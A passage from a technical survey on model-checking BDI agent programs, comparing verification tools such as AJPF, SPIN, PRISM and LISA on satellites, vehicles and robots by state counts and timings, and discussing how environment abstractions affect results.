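The upper line means that whenever the agent changes the fuel line of x, it eventually stops believing that x is broken. The lower line means that a break in x never leads the agent to abort. Two further assumptions are that the satellite receives a route when it asks for one and that following a route brings it to its position. Under these four assumptions, the satellite should eventually believe it is holding its position.

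This result covers failures of thruster x only. Including y and z would have required two more assumptions for each, or eight in total, and the researchers found that the automaton for that formula was too large to construct in a reasonable time. Their other check with thruster failures allows all three to break, but it establishes the weaker result that the satellite either holds its position or believes that a thruster is broken.

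A counterexample would be a run in which every assumption is true but the satellite never holds its position, so the property's automaton has to monitor all the assumptions at once. For each assumption, it has to record at least one yes-or-no fact, such as whether the agent has changed a fuel line and still believes that the thruster is broken. By a rough count, four assumptions give 2⁴ = 16 combinations of these facts, and eight give 2⁸ = 256. An automaton with a few hundred states should be manageable, so the difficulty probably lay in the translation from formula to automaton, which can produce many more states than necessary.

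The rover's twelve waypoints could be split into twelve separate properties, but the assumptions for the satellite cannot be split this way because they must all hold in the same run.

### Faults that testing had missed

Before using AJPF, the researchers tested the satellite's program in simulation, where a separate "gremlin" agent caused hardware failures at chosen moments. They also tested it in a laboratory, where people pushed physical model satellites off course by hand.

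AJPF still found situations that the program did not handle, because information could change faster than the programmers had expected. They added several plans as a result, including these two:

```
+broken(X) :                         // trigger: thruster X reports a break
  { B aborted(thruster_failure) }    // guard: the agent has already aborted
  <- -fixed(X);                      // body: erase the record of a repair

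+broken(X) :                         // trigger: thruster X reports a break
  { B repairable(X, Y), B fixed(X),  // guard: the agent has just repaired X
    ~B aborted(thruster_failure) }   //   and has not aborted
  <- -fixed(X),                      // body: erase the record of the repair
     +!abort(thruster_failure) [perform];   //   and abort
```

The missing plans cover a break that the agent learns of after aborting, and a thruster that breaks again just after a repair. Testing would have revealed that they were missing only if someone had caused a failure at exactly the right point in the agent's reasoning. AJPF revealed it because it tried every combination of the chosen inputs after every action.

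### A search robot and two cruise-control programs

Dennis and colleagues also checked some smaller programs, but give no state counts or times for them. One controls a robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors. They represent the search area as a 3 by 3 grid. The published part of the program has six plans and two belief rules. The robot visits unchecked squares until it finds a person or believes that the whole area is empty. It perceives only whether there is a person in its current square.

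AJPF confirmed that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes it has found someone or that the area is empty. It also confirmed that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has been in every square. The formula for the second property contains nine "eventually" clauses, one for each square. A formula this long can still have a small automaton. A run violates the property if the robot misses even one square, so the automaton can pick a square at the start and monitor only that one.

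A larger grid could be harder to verify. If the robot can choose its own route, as in the earlier rover example, a 10 by 10 grid has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of checked and unchecked squares. Luckcuck and colleagues recall a similar limit in an earlier rover project, where a different checker, Kind 2, could not verify the route planner's requirements on grids larger than 4 by 4.

The cruise-control programs drive a car on a motorway. The version for a single lane is about 25 lines long. It tries to reach the speed limit, brakes when the distance to the car in front becomes unsafe, and lets the driver override it. It has four inputs: whether the distance is safe, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating, and whether the driver is braking. AJPF tried all 16 combinations, including those in which the driver presses both pedals, and confirmed that the agent accelerates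 only when it believes the distance is safe.

The version that can change lanes has about 45 lines of code and seven inputs, which give 128 combinations. It follows the British rule of keeping to the left except to overtake. AJPF confirmed that the agent moves into another lane only if it believes the move is safe.

### Convoys, taxis and ethical choices

AJPF was in use before the satellite study. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* (Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, 2008) reported experiments with it and concluded that this kind of checking was viable. Later projects applied it to more demanding programs.

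*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) concerns vehicles that drive in a convoy behind a leader. A Gwendolen agent in each vehicle asks to join, changes lane once the leader agrees, and then hands over control of speed and steering. One property was that a vehicle never changes lane to join unless it believes the leader has agreed. AJPF took about 12 hours to check some of the properties for a single agent. At the rates of the satellite study, it would have covered between 37,000 and 280,000 states in that time. The researchers considered it infeasible to check the whole convoy with AJPF, so they used a simplified model and another checker.

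They also had to leave two procedures out of the agent, one to keep the convoy safe during temporary communication delays and another to dissolve it if the delays became too serious. With both included, the state space grew so much that AJPF could not verify any property.

*A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) checks a simulated taxi that picks up passengers on a grid. The program has four sets of plans and nine actions. If the taxi cannot avoid a collision, it should hit the obstacle that would cause the least damage. The published check has one passenger and three fixed obstacles, which surround the taxi on three sides at the start. Each obstacle can cause low, moderate or high damage, which gives 27 combinations.

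Even this small scenario had 25,465 states, and the longest path in the search was 444 steps. The taxi agent's memory probably adds to the number of states. As it drives, the agent records every obstacle it finds and the directions that failed to lead to its destination, and it keeps its beliefs about obstacles throughout the run.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applies AJPF to a "consequence engine", a component that predicts the outcome of each possible action and rules out all but the most ethical ones. The researchers built the engine with the same toolkit, though it is not a complete BDI program. They placed a robot and two people on a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot could step in to save them.

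AJPF confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It could not confirm that nobody fell into the hole, because in some runs the hole lay between the robot and one of the people. The researchers then used another checker, which calculates probabilities, and found that this person fell into the hole about 72% of the time, while the other never did. This happened because the robot always moved to a far corner first.

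The researchers then checked the engine without the grid. It had to choose among four actions, and each action could have any combination of four bad outcomes: a person or the robot falling into the hole, or either of them colliding with something. That makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, and AJPF tried them all. The engine stored the predicted outcomes as beliefs, so AJPF must have reached at least that many states, more than in any of the satellite or taxi checks. However, the property concerned a single decision, which the engine makes in only two steps, predicting the outcomes and comparing them.

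The same researchers mention their earlier proof about agents that choose between whole plans on ethical grounds. It showed that such an agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one, and otherwise picks the least unethical.

### Three warehouse robots in vGOAL

*Model Checking of vGOAL* provides the best measurements of how the state space grows with an agent's workload. vGOAL is a language based on GOAL. The researchers generate the program's complete state graph and pass it to an existing checker, instead of running the program inside the checker. Their example has three robots that carry items from two pick-up stations to one drop-off point. The robots compete for locations, and their actions can fail.

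The table shows five of the ten scenarios, run on a 2020 MacBook Air with an Apple M1 processor and 16 GB of memory. The last column gives the number of states divided by the time taken to generate the graph.

| Deliveries per robot | States | Generating the graph | Checking it | States per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, all from the same station | 1,799 | 90 s | 2 s | 20 |
| Two, all from the same station | 8,484 | 1,067 s | 28 s | 7.9 |
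| Two, one from each station | 22,572 | 6,320 s | 225 s | 3.6 |
| Three, with each robot using one station | 22,652 | 6,408 s | 220 s | 3.5 |
| Three, with each robot using both stations | 45,743 | 25,023 s | 1,461 s | 1.8 |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of states grows by a factor of 25 and the time to generate them by a factor of 277, so each state takes longer to generate as the graph gets larger. This could happen if the program compares every new state with a growing list of earlier ones. The total time rises from about a minute and a half to more than seven hours.

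The number of states depends on the variety of deliveries as well as how many there are. With three deliveries per robot, there are about twice as many states when the robots use both stations as when each robot uses only one.

The same experiments show how states multiply when agents run side by side. Alone, the three robots in the last row have 142, 125 and 142 states. Together they have 45,743, which is more than a hundred times the sum of those figures but 1.8% of the roughly 2.5 million possible combinations, presumably in part because two robots cannot occupy the same place. Verification time rises from about four seconds for each robot alone to seven hours for all three together.

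### The published figures side by side

The next table lists these programs, along with the inspection rover, an agent that follows three British rules for road junctions, and an agent for unmanned aircraft. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Agent | Size of program | Inputs | States | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection rover (Luckcuck and colleagues) | 6 main plans | Radiation warnings, results of moves | — | — | — |
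| Search robot (Dennis and colleagues) | 6 plans, 2 belief rules | 1 | — | — | — |
| Cruise control, one lane (Dennis and colleagues) | About 25 lines | 4 | — | — | — |
| Cruise control, several lanes (Dennis and colleagues) | About 45 lines | 7 | — | — | — |
| Satellite (Dennis and colleagues) | 21 plans, 1 belief rule | 2 to 8 | 33 to 16,609 | 10 s to 1 h 19 min | 2.8 GHz MacBook, 8 GB |
| Formation leader (Dennis and colleagues) | 11 plans, 7 belief rules | 4 | 1,381 to 3,333 | 11 min to 1 h 5 min | 2.8 GHz MacBook, 8 GB |
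| Convoy vehicle (*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*) | — | — | — | About 12 h | — |
| Taxi (Fernandes and colleagues) | 4 sets of plans | Damage levels of 3 obstacles | 25,465 | — | 2.7 GHz MacBook Pro, 8 GB |
| Consequence engine (*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*) | 2 rules | 16 | At least 65,536, by calculation | — | — |
| Road-junction agent | — | — | — | — | — |
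| Unmanned aircraft, checked against the Rules of the Air | — | — | — | — | — |
| Three warehouse robots (*Model Checking of vGOAL*) | — | Failures of actions | 1,799 to 45,743 | 1.5 min to 7 h 21 min | M1 MacBook Air, 16 GB |

The programs whose sizes are known have at most a few dozen plans, and the known verification times range from seconds to half a day. Too many figures are missing to work out how time depends on the length of a program. The satellite study suggests that length is a poor predictor of time, because the same 21 plans produced either 33 or 16,609 states, depending on the inputs and the property being checked.

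These figures also do not set a firm upper limit, because researchers mostly publish the checks that finished, and every computer named in the table is a laptop. The best evidence about the limit comes from the failures: the formula for three thrusters, the procedures for communication delays and the convoy as a whole.

### Two recent comparisons from outside BDI programming

Other kinds of model checking can handle far more states per second. *TraceFix* (2026) used TLC, a model checker for the specification language TLA+, to check protocols for coordinating teams of AI agents, such as rules about who may send a message or use a shared resource. The protocols had between 30 and 7.7 million states, and every check finished within 60 seconds. TLC therefore checked the largest protocol at a rate of at least 128,000 states per second, about 19,000 times the highest rate in the satellite study.

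The results are not directly comparable, because TLC examines a compact description of a protocol, whereas AJPF runs an agent's program through an interpreter. *TraceFix* also reports that time did not follow the number of states, but probably for a different reason. Most of its checks took less than a second, so starting the checker may have taken longer than exploring the states. In the satellite study, individual states took a long time to explore, and some took much longer than others.

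*BehaVerify* (2026) compares two ways of translating behaviour trees for a model checker. A behaviour tree controls a robot by arranging its conditions and actions in a tree. For a tree with 263 nodes, a direct translation had about 74,000 reachable states, and checking one property took 53 seconds. A translation of the same tree that skips intermediate steps had about 770 reachable states, and the check took 0.11 seconds.

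With the shorter translation, checking a tree of 2,055 nodes took 2.2 seconds for a property in a branching-time logic and 154 seconds for one in linear temporal logic. The direct translation had already exceeded the five-minute limit at 519 nodes. Behaviour trees have no beliefs or intentions, so these times do not apply to BDI programs. However, the results show that a program with thousands of parts can have only a few thousand reachable states, and that the number of states depends heavily on which intermediate steps the checker treats as separate states.

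## Faster checkers and simpler agent languages

In the satellite study, AJPF explored an average of 2.2 states per second. Some researchers have tried to speed up checking by moving some or all of the work to other tools, while others have designed agent languages that are easier to check. How much either approach helps depends on why AJPF is slow.

### What one state costs

The Gwendolen interpreter runs on PathFinder's virtual machine, which is itself a Java program running on an ordinary Java virtual machine. One step of a plan therefore becomes many instructions for PathFinder's machine, and each of those becomes many more for the ordinary one. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2018) identify generating states this way as the main cause of AJPF's slowness. The search for a violation, by contrast, runs directly on the ordinary machine.

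Guards and belief rules add to the work, as they did for the satellite leader. Like the logic programming language Prolog, the interpreter tries to match each condition with a belief or a rule, and if a later condition fails, it goes back and tries another match. Each attempt adds Java code for the slower machine to run.

PathFinder also has to recognise states it has already visited. If an interpreter stored its beliefs in the order they arrived, the same two beliefs in a different order would count as a new state. An interpreter designed for PathFinder therefore keeps every set in a standard order. According to Dennis and colleagues, most BDI interpreters are written in Java but would probably need significant changes before PathFinder could check programs running on them.

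As a result, AJPF can be much slower than other checkers. In one comparison, SPIN verified a property in 65 seconds, while AJPF took nine hours, about 500 times as long.

Checking a real program is typically much slower than checking a model of it, but the result applies to the code that will run. Dennis and colleagues accept the slower checking in the satellite study because working on the program directly avoids an extra level of abstraction. This matters most when a regulator has to certify the system, since evidence about the program itself is worth more than evidence about an idealised copy.

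Hand-written models can contain errors. In *A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2*, Groote and de Vink (2026) recall a 169-page formal model of a handheld communicator, which their group wrote while Philips was developing the device. The group had silently assumed that a formal model would be correct, but when they used it to test the infrared link, they found that the model itself could deadlock.

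The benefit depends on which interpreter the robot uses. AJPF checks a program as it runs on an AIL interpreter, but the standard interpreter for the same language is often faster and more up to date. Dennis and colleagues compare this to choosing between C compilers and suggest using the AIL version where certification matters.

### Generating the states once

AJPF normally regenerates the states for every property. Two-stage verification avoids this by saving the states in a form another checker can read. Hunter and colleagues first did this with PathFinder for Brahms, another agent language, and Dennis, Fisher and Webster extended the idea to any language with an AIL interpreter.

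The user first lists the facts that the properties mention, such as whether the agent believes `danger_red`. AJPF then runs the program through all its branches without searching for violations. It numbers each state, notes which states can follow it and records which of the listed facts are true there. Finally, it writes the resulting graph in the other checker's language. For SPIN, part of the rover's graph would look roughly like this:

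```
bool danger_red, going_0;              // the facts that the property mentions

state4: danger_red = false; going_0 = false;
        if                             // two readings are possible
        :: goto state5;
        :: goto state9;
        fi;
state5: danger_red = true;  going_0 = false; goto state6;
state6: danger_red = true;  going_0 = true;  goto state7;
```

The plans, guards and intentions are gone, so SPIN can move from state to state very quickly, but it can check only properties of the listed facts.

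Dennis and colleagues tested this on a satellite leader, using six properties of increasing length and a 2.8 GHz MacBook with 8 GB of memory. The second column below shows the number of separate facts in each formula.

| Property | Facts | AJPF alone | AJPF generating the graph | SPIN checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s |
| 2 | 3 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 4 s | 5 s |
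| 3 | 5 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s |
| 4 | 7 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 18 s | 11 s |
| 5 | 9 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s |
| 6 | 10 | Failed | 22 min 3 s | 24 s |

For a single property, the export saves almost no time, because generating the graph takes nearly all of it. Generation also slows down as the properties get longer, even though AJPF no longer tests them, because AJPF must still work out whether every listed fact is true after each step of the interpreter. Each additional fact adds a little over a minute to the total.

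The saving comes from reusing the graph. The sixth property mentions every fact that appears in the other five, so its graph would serve for all six. Generating it and running SPIN six times would take about 23 minutes, whereas AJPF needed 80 minutes for the first five properties alone. SPIN also checked the sixth property, for which AJPF ran out of stack memory while building the property's automaton. The same kind of failure prevented the satellite researchers from checking all three thrusters in one formula.

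Exporting has some drawbacks. When AJPF checks that something eventually happens, it can abandon a branch as soon as the event occurs, but a graph used to check several properties has to include the states after the event. A regulator may also require separate evidence that SPIN is reliable, and perhaps evidence about the combination of AJPF and SPIN. But SPIN has had decades of development, and its treatment of temporal logic is better tested than AJPF's.

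The translation has to preserve only the numbering, the transitions and the truth of each fact. Dennis and colleagues argue that it hardly weakens the link to the program, because AJPF's own search already works on such a graph.

The same method makes it possible to use PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. The researchers used it for an unmanned aircraft whose sensor detects only 90% of impending collisions. They wrote a Java class for random choices that makes PathFinder try each option once and label the branch with its probability. An ordinary random decimal number would have produced 2⁶⁴ branches. As expected, PRISM calculated a 0.9 probability that the aircraft would evade a possible collision.

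The largest version of this model had 408 states. AJPF took 19 seconds to generate them, and PRISM took 1.3 seconds to check the result. AJPF could not have done this check alone, because its logic cannot express probabilities.

### A checker for GOAL and an encoding in bigraphs

Another way to save time is to keep the interpreter but drop PathFinder. *Model checking GOAL agents*, a talk abstract from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, describes performance as perhaps an even greater problem for agent programs than for conventional model checking. It proposes reusing existing agent technology to build faster checkers.

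Jongmans, Hindriks and Van Riemsdijk (2010), in *Model checking agent programs by using the program interpreter*, did this for GOAL. Their checker uses the interpreter to generate the next states, keeps its own record of the states it has visited and compares them with the property's automaton. They tested it against a checker based on Maude, a system for executing formal definitions, and against the combination of AIL and PathFinder. Their checker performed significantly better than both. It used no technique to reduce the number of states, so the improvement must have come from handling each state more efficiently.

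This approach runs the program in its usual interpreter, which avoids translation errors. But the checker has to save and restore the agent's state correctly. PathFinder does this for any Java program by saving everything in memory, whereas the designers of a GOAL checker must decide what to include in a state. If they left out something that affects later decisions, the checker would treat two different states as the same and could miss a violation.

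A checker that avoids PathFinder is not necessarily faster. The vGOAL work did not use PathFinder either, yet its rates for the warehouse robots were not far from AJPF's.

*Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) replaces the interpreter with rewriting rules for CAN, a compact BDI language that researchers use to define how agents behave. It represents an agent's beliefs, plans and intentions as a bigraph, a diagram that shows which items lie inside others and which are linked. Each CAN rule becomes one or more rules for changing the diagram. The BigraphER tool applies these rules in every possible way and exports the resulting states to PRISM.

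The example is a drone that retrieves an object and has nine plans. It can choose among three flight paths, returns to base if a sensor fails, and lands and reports its position if the engine fails. One of the properties checked is that if an intention is blocked before it is complete, the agent eventually marks the task as failed. The model has 44 states and 44 transitions, and all the properties hold.

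These numbers show that the encoding works, but not that it can handle large programs. Reaching 44 states from a single starting state takes at least 43 transitions, and the model has 44, so its paths hardly ever rejoin. The state count also omits many internal states that BigraphER has to generate but does not include in the final model.

The result holds only if the rewriting rules match the definition of CAN. CAN leaves out implementation details such as data structures, so a proof about a CAN agent applies to a robot only if the robot's software follows the same rules.

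### LISA, a language designed for checking

The Limited Instruction Set Agent (LISA) simplifies the agent language instead of speeding up the checker. Izzo, Qu and Veres derived it from Jason and described it first in *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* and more fully in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2018).

Since a Jason agent handles only one event and one action per cycle, its state must include all waiting events and intentions. LISA handles all new events at once and advances every active plan by one action per cycle, so it doesn't have to choose an event or an intention.

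If two ten-step plans start together and both advance in every cycle, this can reduce the 121 combinations of positions to 11. The reduction is smaller in practice, because plans can start at different times and LISA suspends a plan that is waiting for an action to finish.

Running plans in parallel can also produce contradictory actions. Izzo and colleagues give the example of one plan that steers left while another steers right. They address this by having PRISM calculate the highest probability that both steps occur in the same cycle, but the programmer still has to request this check.

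LISA also stores goals as beliefs. The researchers argue that the distinction between goals and beliefs matters little in practice, since both can trigger plans. But it matters when writing properties, because LISA has no separate operator for goals and programmers have to express the difference in the names of the beliefs.

#### Why the agent is a Markov chain

A discrete-time Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability for each transition. These probabilities depend only on the current state and not on how the system reached it. The argument that a LISA agent is such a chain runs as follows:

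1. Record the agent's state at the end of each reasoning cycle.
2. From that state, the agent's own next moves are fixed. It applies its rules, starts the plans that have been triggered and advances the active ones.
3. Chance enters only through new percepts and reports from actions, and the programmer specifies how likely these are.
4. The current state therefore determines the probability of every possible next state.

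The second step requires the state to contain everything that the next cycle depends on. The 2016 paper takes the state to be the set of current beliefs, on the assumption that some beliefs record which actions are in progress. But a plan starts when a belief changes, and the current beliefs do not show which of them have just changed. The later paper therefore adds the current events and the position reached in each plan. With *n* possible beliefs, the limits are:

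```
2016 paper:    subsets of beliefs                          at most 2^n states
later paper:   subsets of beliefs × subsets of events
               × positions in the plans                    at most 4^n × positions
```

The later paper also requires all plans to have different triggering conditions. Otherwise, one event could make several plans applicable, and the agent would have to choose between them. The model would then be a Markov decision process, which is a Markov chain with choices, and PRISM would calculate the lowest and highest probabilities that the choices allow.

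This requirement is not quite strong enough. One plan might respond to any radiation warning and another only to a warning received when the battery is low. Their conditions differ, but both plans apply if a warning arrives when the battery is low. The agent has no choice to make only if no two conditions for the same event can be true at once.

Both limits still grow exponentially. Under the later definition, ten possible beliefs allow about a million combinations of beliefs and events, and twenty allow about a trillion, before counting the positions in the plans. LISA removes some of the factors that multiply the number of states, but each new belief can still multiply that number.

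#### A mine-hunting vessel

Izzo and colleagues tested LISA on a program for an unmanned vessel that searches for mines. The program has ten plans, three logic rules and four percepts, and its actions can return five kinds of report. They wrote one version that meets the condition for a Markov chain and another that leaves some choices open. On a 2.4 GHz laptop with 16 GB of memory, PRISM calculated the probability of completing the mission within 100 steps.

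| | Markov chain | Markov decision process |
|---|---|---|
| States | 157,072 | 270,268 |
| Time to build the model | 38.1 s | 38.1 s |
| Time to check it | 2.1 s | 1.9 s |
| Probability of success | 0.639 | At least 0.636 |

PRISM built these models at about 4,100 and 7,100 states per second, roughly 1,900 and 3,200 times the average rate in the satellite study. The program is moderately sized for a verified BDI agent, but its models have more states than any AJPF check with a published state count.

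Some of these states exist only to represent delays. For example, when an operator takes about five cycles to reply, the generated model replaces a yes-or-no belief with a counter from 0 to 5.

PRISM checks a translation of the program, which a script produces in a fraction of a second. The result depends on whether the script translates the program correctly and whether the vessel's interpreter follows the same cycle as the model. It also depends on the programmer's estimates, such as how often the sea will become too rough. AJPF needs no such estimates to confirm that an agent never makes a certain choice, because it tries every combination of inputs that the simulated environment allows.

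Once PRISM has built the model, it can answer many further questions in seconds. The researchers therefore propose that a vessel could use it during a mission to choose the plan most likely to succeed.

### How far the gains of general checkers carry over

General model checkers were once slow too. Groote and de Vink describe the development of mCRL2, a language and toolset for modelling systems that exchange messages. Its predecessor, μCRL, took many hours to generate the 74 states of its first realistic model, a simple protocol for resending lost messages, though the developers soon made it vastly faster. The tools can now generate more than 100,000 states per second and handle about 10¹⁰ states individually.

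The rates reported for agent programs are far lower. They were measured on different computers in different years, so only the large differences in this table mean much.

| Tool and example | States per second | How it finds the next state |
|---|---|---|
| AJPF, satellites | 0.85 to 6.6 | Runs the program inside PathFinder |
| AJPF exporting to PRISM, aircraft | 14 to 21 | Runs the program inside PathFinder |
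| vGOAL, warehouse robots | 1.8 to 20 | Applies the language's rules without PathFinder |
| PRISM, LISA vessel | 4,100 to 7,100 | Processes many states of a translated model together |
| mCRL2, depending on the model | Over 100,000 | Applies rules from a simplified model |

Much of the engineering behind mCRL2 could in principle benefit agent programs. Its tools first convert every model into a list of rules, each with a condition, an action and an effect, which resembles a list of BDI plans. They store each expression only once, so they can check whether two are equal by comparing addresses. They also compile the equations that define the data into fast machine code. A checker could treat beliefs and guards the same way, but not while it runs an unmodified interpreter inside PathFinder.

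LISA's simplifications also parallel those of μCRL, which began as a reaction to a European project for a common language into which engineers could translate all others. That language had to accommodate so many features that nobody ever finished a tool for it. μCRL kept only a few constructs and succeeded.

A faster checker alone would help only up to a point. If the growth seen in the satellite study continued, 21 inputs would produce about 10¹⁰ states, roughly the most mCRL2 can handle individually. At 100,000 states per second, generating them would take 28 hours.

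Symbolic model checking can handle much larger state spaces because it does not list states one by one. It usually represents a whole set of states as a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no tests that merges identical parts. The set of all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of 100 yes-or-no facts needs only a single node, because there is nothing to test. Groote and de Vink cite a 1992 paper by Burch, Clarke and colleagues titled *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond*. The symbolic tools for mCRL2 have since solved systems of equations with well over 10⁵⁰ variables, which play a role similar to states. However, the size of a diagram depends on how regular the set is, and an irregular set can need an enormous diagram.

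This method requires a formula that describes all the transitions at once. AJPF has none, because it finds each transition by running Java code. Exporting its graph does not help, because AJPF has by then already generated every state individually, and the numbered states no longer show the regularities that a diagram could use.

LISA's translation does provide a suitable description, and PRISM stores the model as a type of decision diagram. This probably explains why PRISM built the vessel's larger model as quickly as the smaller one. The translation is possible because LISA has a fixed list of beliefs, each of which becomes a variable. A Gwendolen program can create beliefs as it runs, such as one with a new identifier for every move, so a translator would first have to limit them to a finite list.

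Groote and de Vink recommend that designers of new modelling languages translate them for an existing checker, since building a separate one now takes too much work. They also warn that better algorithms are not enough, because in their experience the number of states depends heavily on how people write the model, a subject that researchers have somewhat neglected.

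## Checking decisions against a simplified world

AJPF runs an agent's real program, so the main thing people have to model by hand is the agent's surroundings. Because nobody can describe a motorway or an orbit in full, the checker works with an abstraction, a simplified description that keeps some distinctions and drops the rest. For instance, the cruise-control agent receives only a safe or unsafe reading for the distance to the car in front, not the distance in metres. Whether a result applies to the real car depends on what the abstraction drops.

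### Allowing more than can happen

An over-approximation is an abstraction that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Take a run to be a record of what the agent perceives, believes and does. If a checker finds no violation of a property φ in the over-approximation, the result carries over to the real system:

```
Runs(real)  ⊆ Runs(model)     the model allows every real run
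Runs(model) ⊆ Runs(φ)         every run of the model satisfies φ
---------------------------
Runs(real)  ⊆ Runs(φ)         so every real run satisfies φ
```

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The argument works for any property that must hold in all runs, which is the only kind AJPF checks. It would not work for a claim that something is possible, such as "the car can reach the speed limit", because the run that reaches it might exist only in the model.

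The price of the extra runs is false alarms. AJPF may report a run that violates the property in the model but could never happen. The single-lane cruise-control program shows how hard it can be to recognise one. Its simulated environment supplies every combination of four percepts, so it sometimes reports that the driver is braking and accelerating at once. Two plans respond to the pedals:

```
+driver_accelerates :                // trigger: the driver accelerates
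  { B safe, ~B driver_brakes,        // guard: safe distance, no braking
    B driver_accelerates }
  <- perf(accelerate);               // body: accelerate

+driver_brakes :                     // trigger: the driver brakes
  { B driver_brakes }                // guard: the driver is still braking
  <- perf(brake);                    // body: brake
```

When both percepts arrive together, the upper plan's guard fails and the agent brakes. If the programmer had left `~B driver_brakes` out of that guard, the agent could accelerate while believing that the driver was braking, and AJPF would report a violation of any property that forbade this. A programmer who thought the combination impossible would dismiss the report, although a driver can press both pedals. Dennis and colleagues add that a faulty sensor could report both even if the driver had not pressed both. They therefore leave open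 whether this case is unrealistic.

Properties with "eventually" almost always raise false alarms in such a model. The model allows the environment to withhold any percept forever, so there is always a run in which the satellite never receives a route. The satellite properties therefore had to start from assumptions such as "routes arrive".

### From sensor readings to beliefs

An over-approximation has to include every percept the agent could receive, so someone has to find out what these are. In the satellite, a separate program called the abstraction engine sits between the sensors and the agent and turns numbers into discrete beliefs. Dennis and colleagues wrote it in an extended version of Gwendolen, in which +Σ and -Σ add and remove beliefs that the engine shares with the agent. One of its plans reads:

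```
+thruster(X,L1,L2,P,C,V) :           // trigger: new readings for thruster X
  { B thruster_bank_line(X,N,L),     // guard: its fuel line is known,
    ~B broken(X), P < 1 }            //   no break so far, low output pressure
  <- +Σ broken(X);                   // body: share the belief that X is broken
```

The agent never receives the pressure P, only the belief `broken(X)`.

To list the possible percepts, the researchers searched the engine's code for the two Σ symbols. They found four kinds of shared belief: that the satellite is close to a position, that a thruster is broken, that a thruster is using a particular fuel line, and that a route to a position is available. With eight position names, three thrusters and two fuel lines per thruster, there are 8 + 3 + 6 + 8 = 25 yes-or-no inputs, which have about 34 million combinations. The researchers supplied at most eight inputs per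 check, which gives at most 256 combinations.

Routes also have names, which another component computes, so nobody could list them in advance. But the agent passes the name on without examining it, so a single placeholder could stand for every possible name.

During the check, the Java code that stands in for the rest of the satellite also replaces the abstraction engine. It picks each new set of inputs at random, and PathFinder explores every possible choice. A thruster can break, recover and break again within three actions, and an action may or may not have its intended effect.

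The check therefore does not depend on the pressure threshold, which affects only whether the agent's belief is true. If the engine reported a break at the wrong pressure, AJPF would still have covered the agent's response to the report.

The leader has no sensors, so it has no abstraction engine. Its inputs are messages, and the researchers worked out which messages it could receive by reading the programs of the satellites that send them.

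### What the agent believes and what is true

A conventional safety property states that nothing bad ever happens, for example that two cars never collide. Checking it requires a model in which cars can collide, with speeds, distances and braking. Dennis and colleagues avoid this by asking about the agent's beliefs instead. There are two ways to do so, and they are not equivalent:

```
[] ~bad              nothing bad ever happens
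[] B(agent, ~bad)    the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening
[] ~B(agent, bad)    the agent never believes that something bad is happening
```

The paper prints the middle formula but describes it in words that fit the last one. An agent with no information satisfies the last formula but not the middle one. AJPF can check only the last one directly, because its belief operator applies only to simple statements without a "not".

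On its own, the last formula is easy to satisfy, because an agent that never forms beliefs about danger will pass. Properties that connect a belief to a choice are more informative. One example is that the cruise-control agent accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe. Checking such properties can show whether the agent decides as a competent human operator would with the same information.

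The shift to beliefs gives up any direct conclusion about the world. To get one back, the verifier has to add assumptions about the sensors and motors. Dennis and colleagues demonstrate this with the search robot, which AJPF had shown to visit every square if it never believes it sees a person. To prove that the robot actually finds the person, they assumed that:

- the robot believes it sees a person exactly when one is in its square;
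- it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there;
- the person does not move.

An automated prover then derived the conclusion for the 3 by 3 grid. The proof fails without the last assumption, because a moving person might never be in the same square as the robot.

No real sensor meets the first assumption perfectly. Dennis and colleagues would like to prove statements with probabilities, for example about a robot whose sensor data is correct 98% of the time. For now, they argue that an assumption is easier to notice when it is written into a theorem than when it is in the code of a detailed simulation.

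### Simplifications that leave cases out

The argument for over-approximation fails if the model omits even one real run that matters. Some of the simplifications in the satellite study leave out such runs.

The check on repairs covered only thruster x, so it could have missed a fault in the plans for a satellite with two broken thrusters.

The researchers also restrict timing to limit the search, treating reasoning as instantaneous and letting inputs change only when the agent acts. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a later implementation in which inputs also change when the agent goes to sleep.

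Assuming that inputs change only when the agent acts can hide errors, as in the inspection rover's program. Before driving to a waypoint, the agent checks that there is no radiation warning, records its destination and then orders the move. Under this assumption, no warning can arrive between the check and the order, so a model checker would confirm that the rover never orders a move to a waypoint while it believes there is red-level radiation. In a real waste store, a warning could arrive in that gap and the agent would still order the move, even if its plan for red warnings soon sent it to the door.

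Other omissions are harmless. In the checks with thruster failures, the environment could report that a thruster was using its first fuel line but never that it was using its second. The published program's only rule about fuel lines tests for the first one, so the agent makes the same decisions whether it believes a thruster is on the second line or has no information about the line.

A reader of a verification report can test each simplification by asking whether every input sequence the real agent could receive has a counterpart in the model. The answers for the satellite study follow.

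| Simplification | Effect | Where a reader can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplied inputs can occur in any combination | Adds cases | Description of the method |
| One placeholder stands for all route names | Merges cases that the program treats alike | Explanation in the text, which the program's code confirms |
| Only thruster x can break | Leaves cases out | Table of inputs |
| Reports of arrival concern only the middle position | Leaves cases out | Table of inputs |
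| Inputs change only when the agent acts | Leaves timings out | Description of the method |
| No unknown agents or corrupted messages | Leaves cases out | Remark in the text |
| Routes arrive on request | Narrows the claim | The formula itself |

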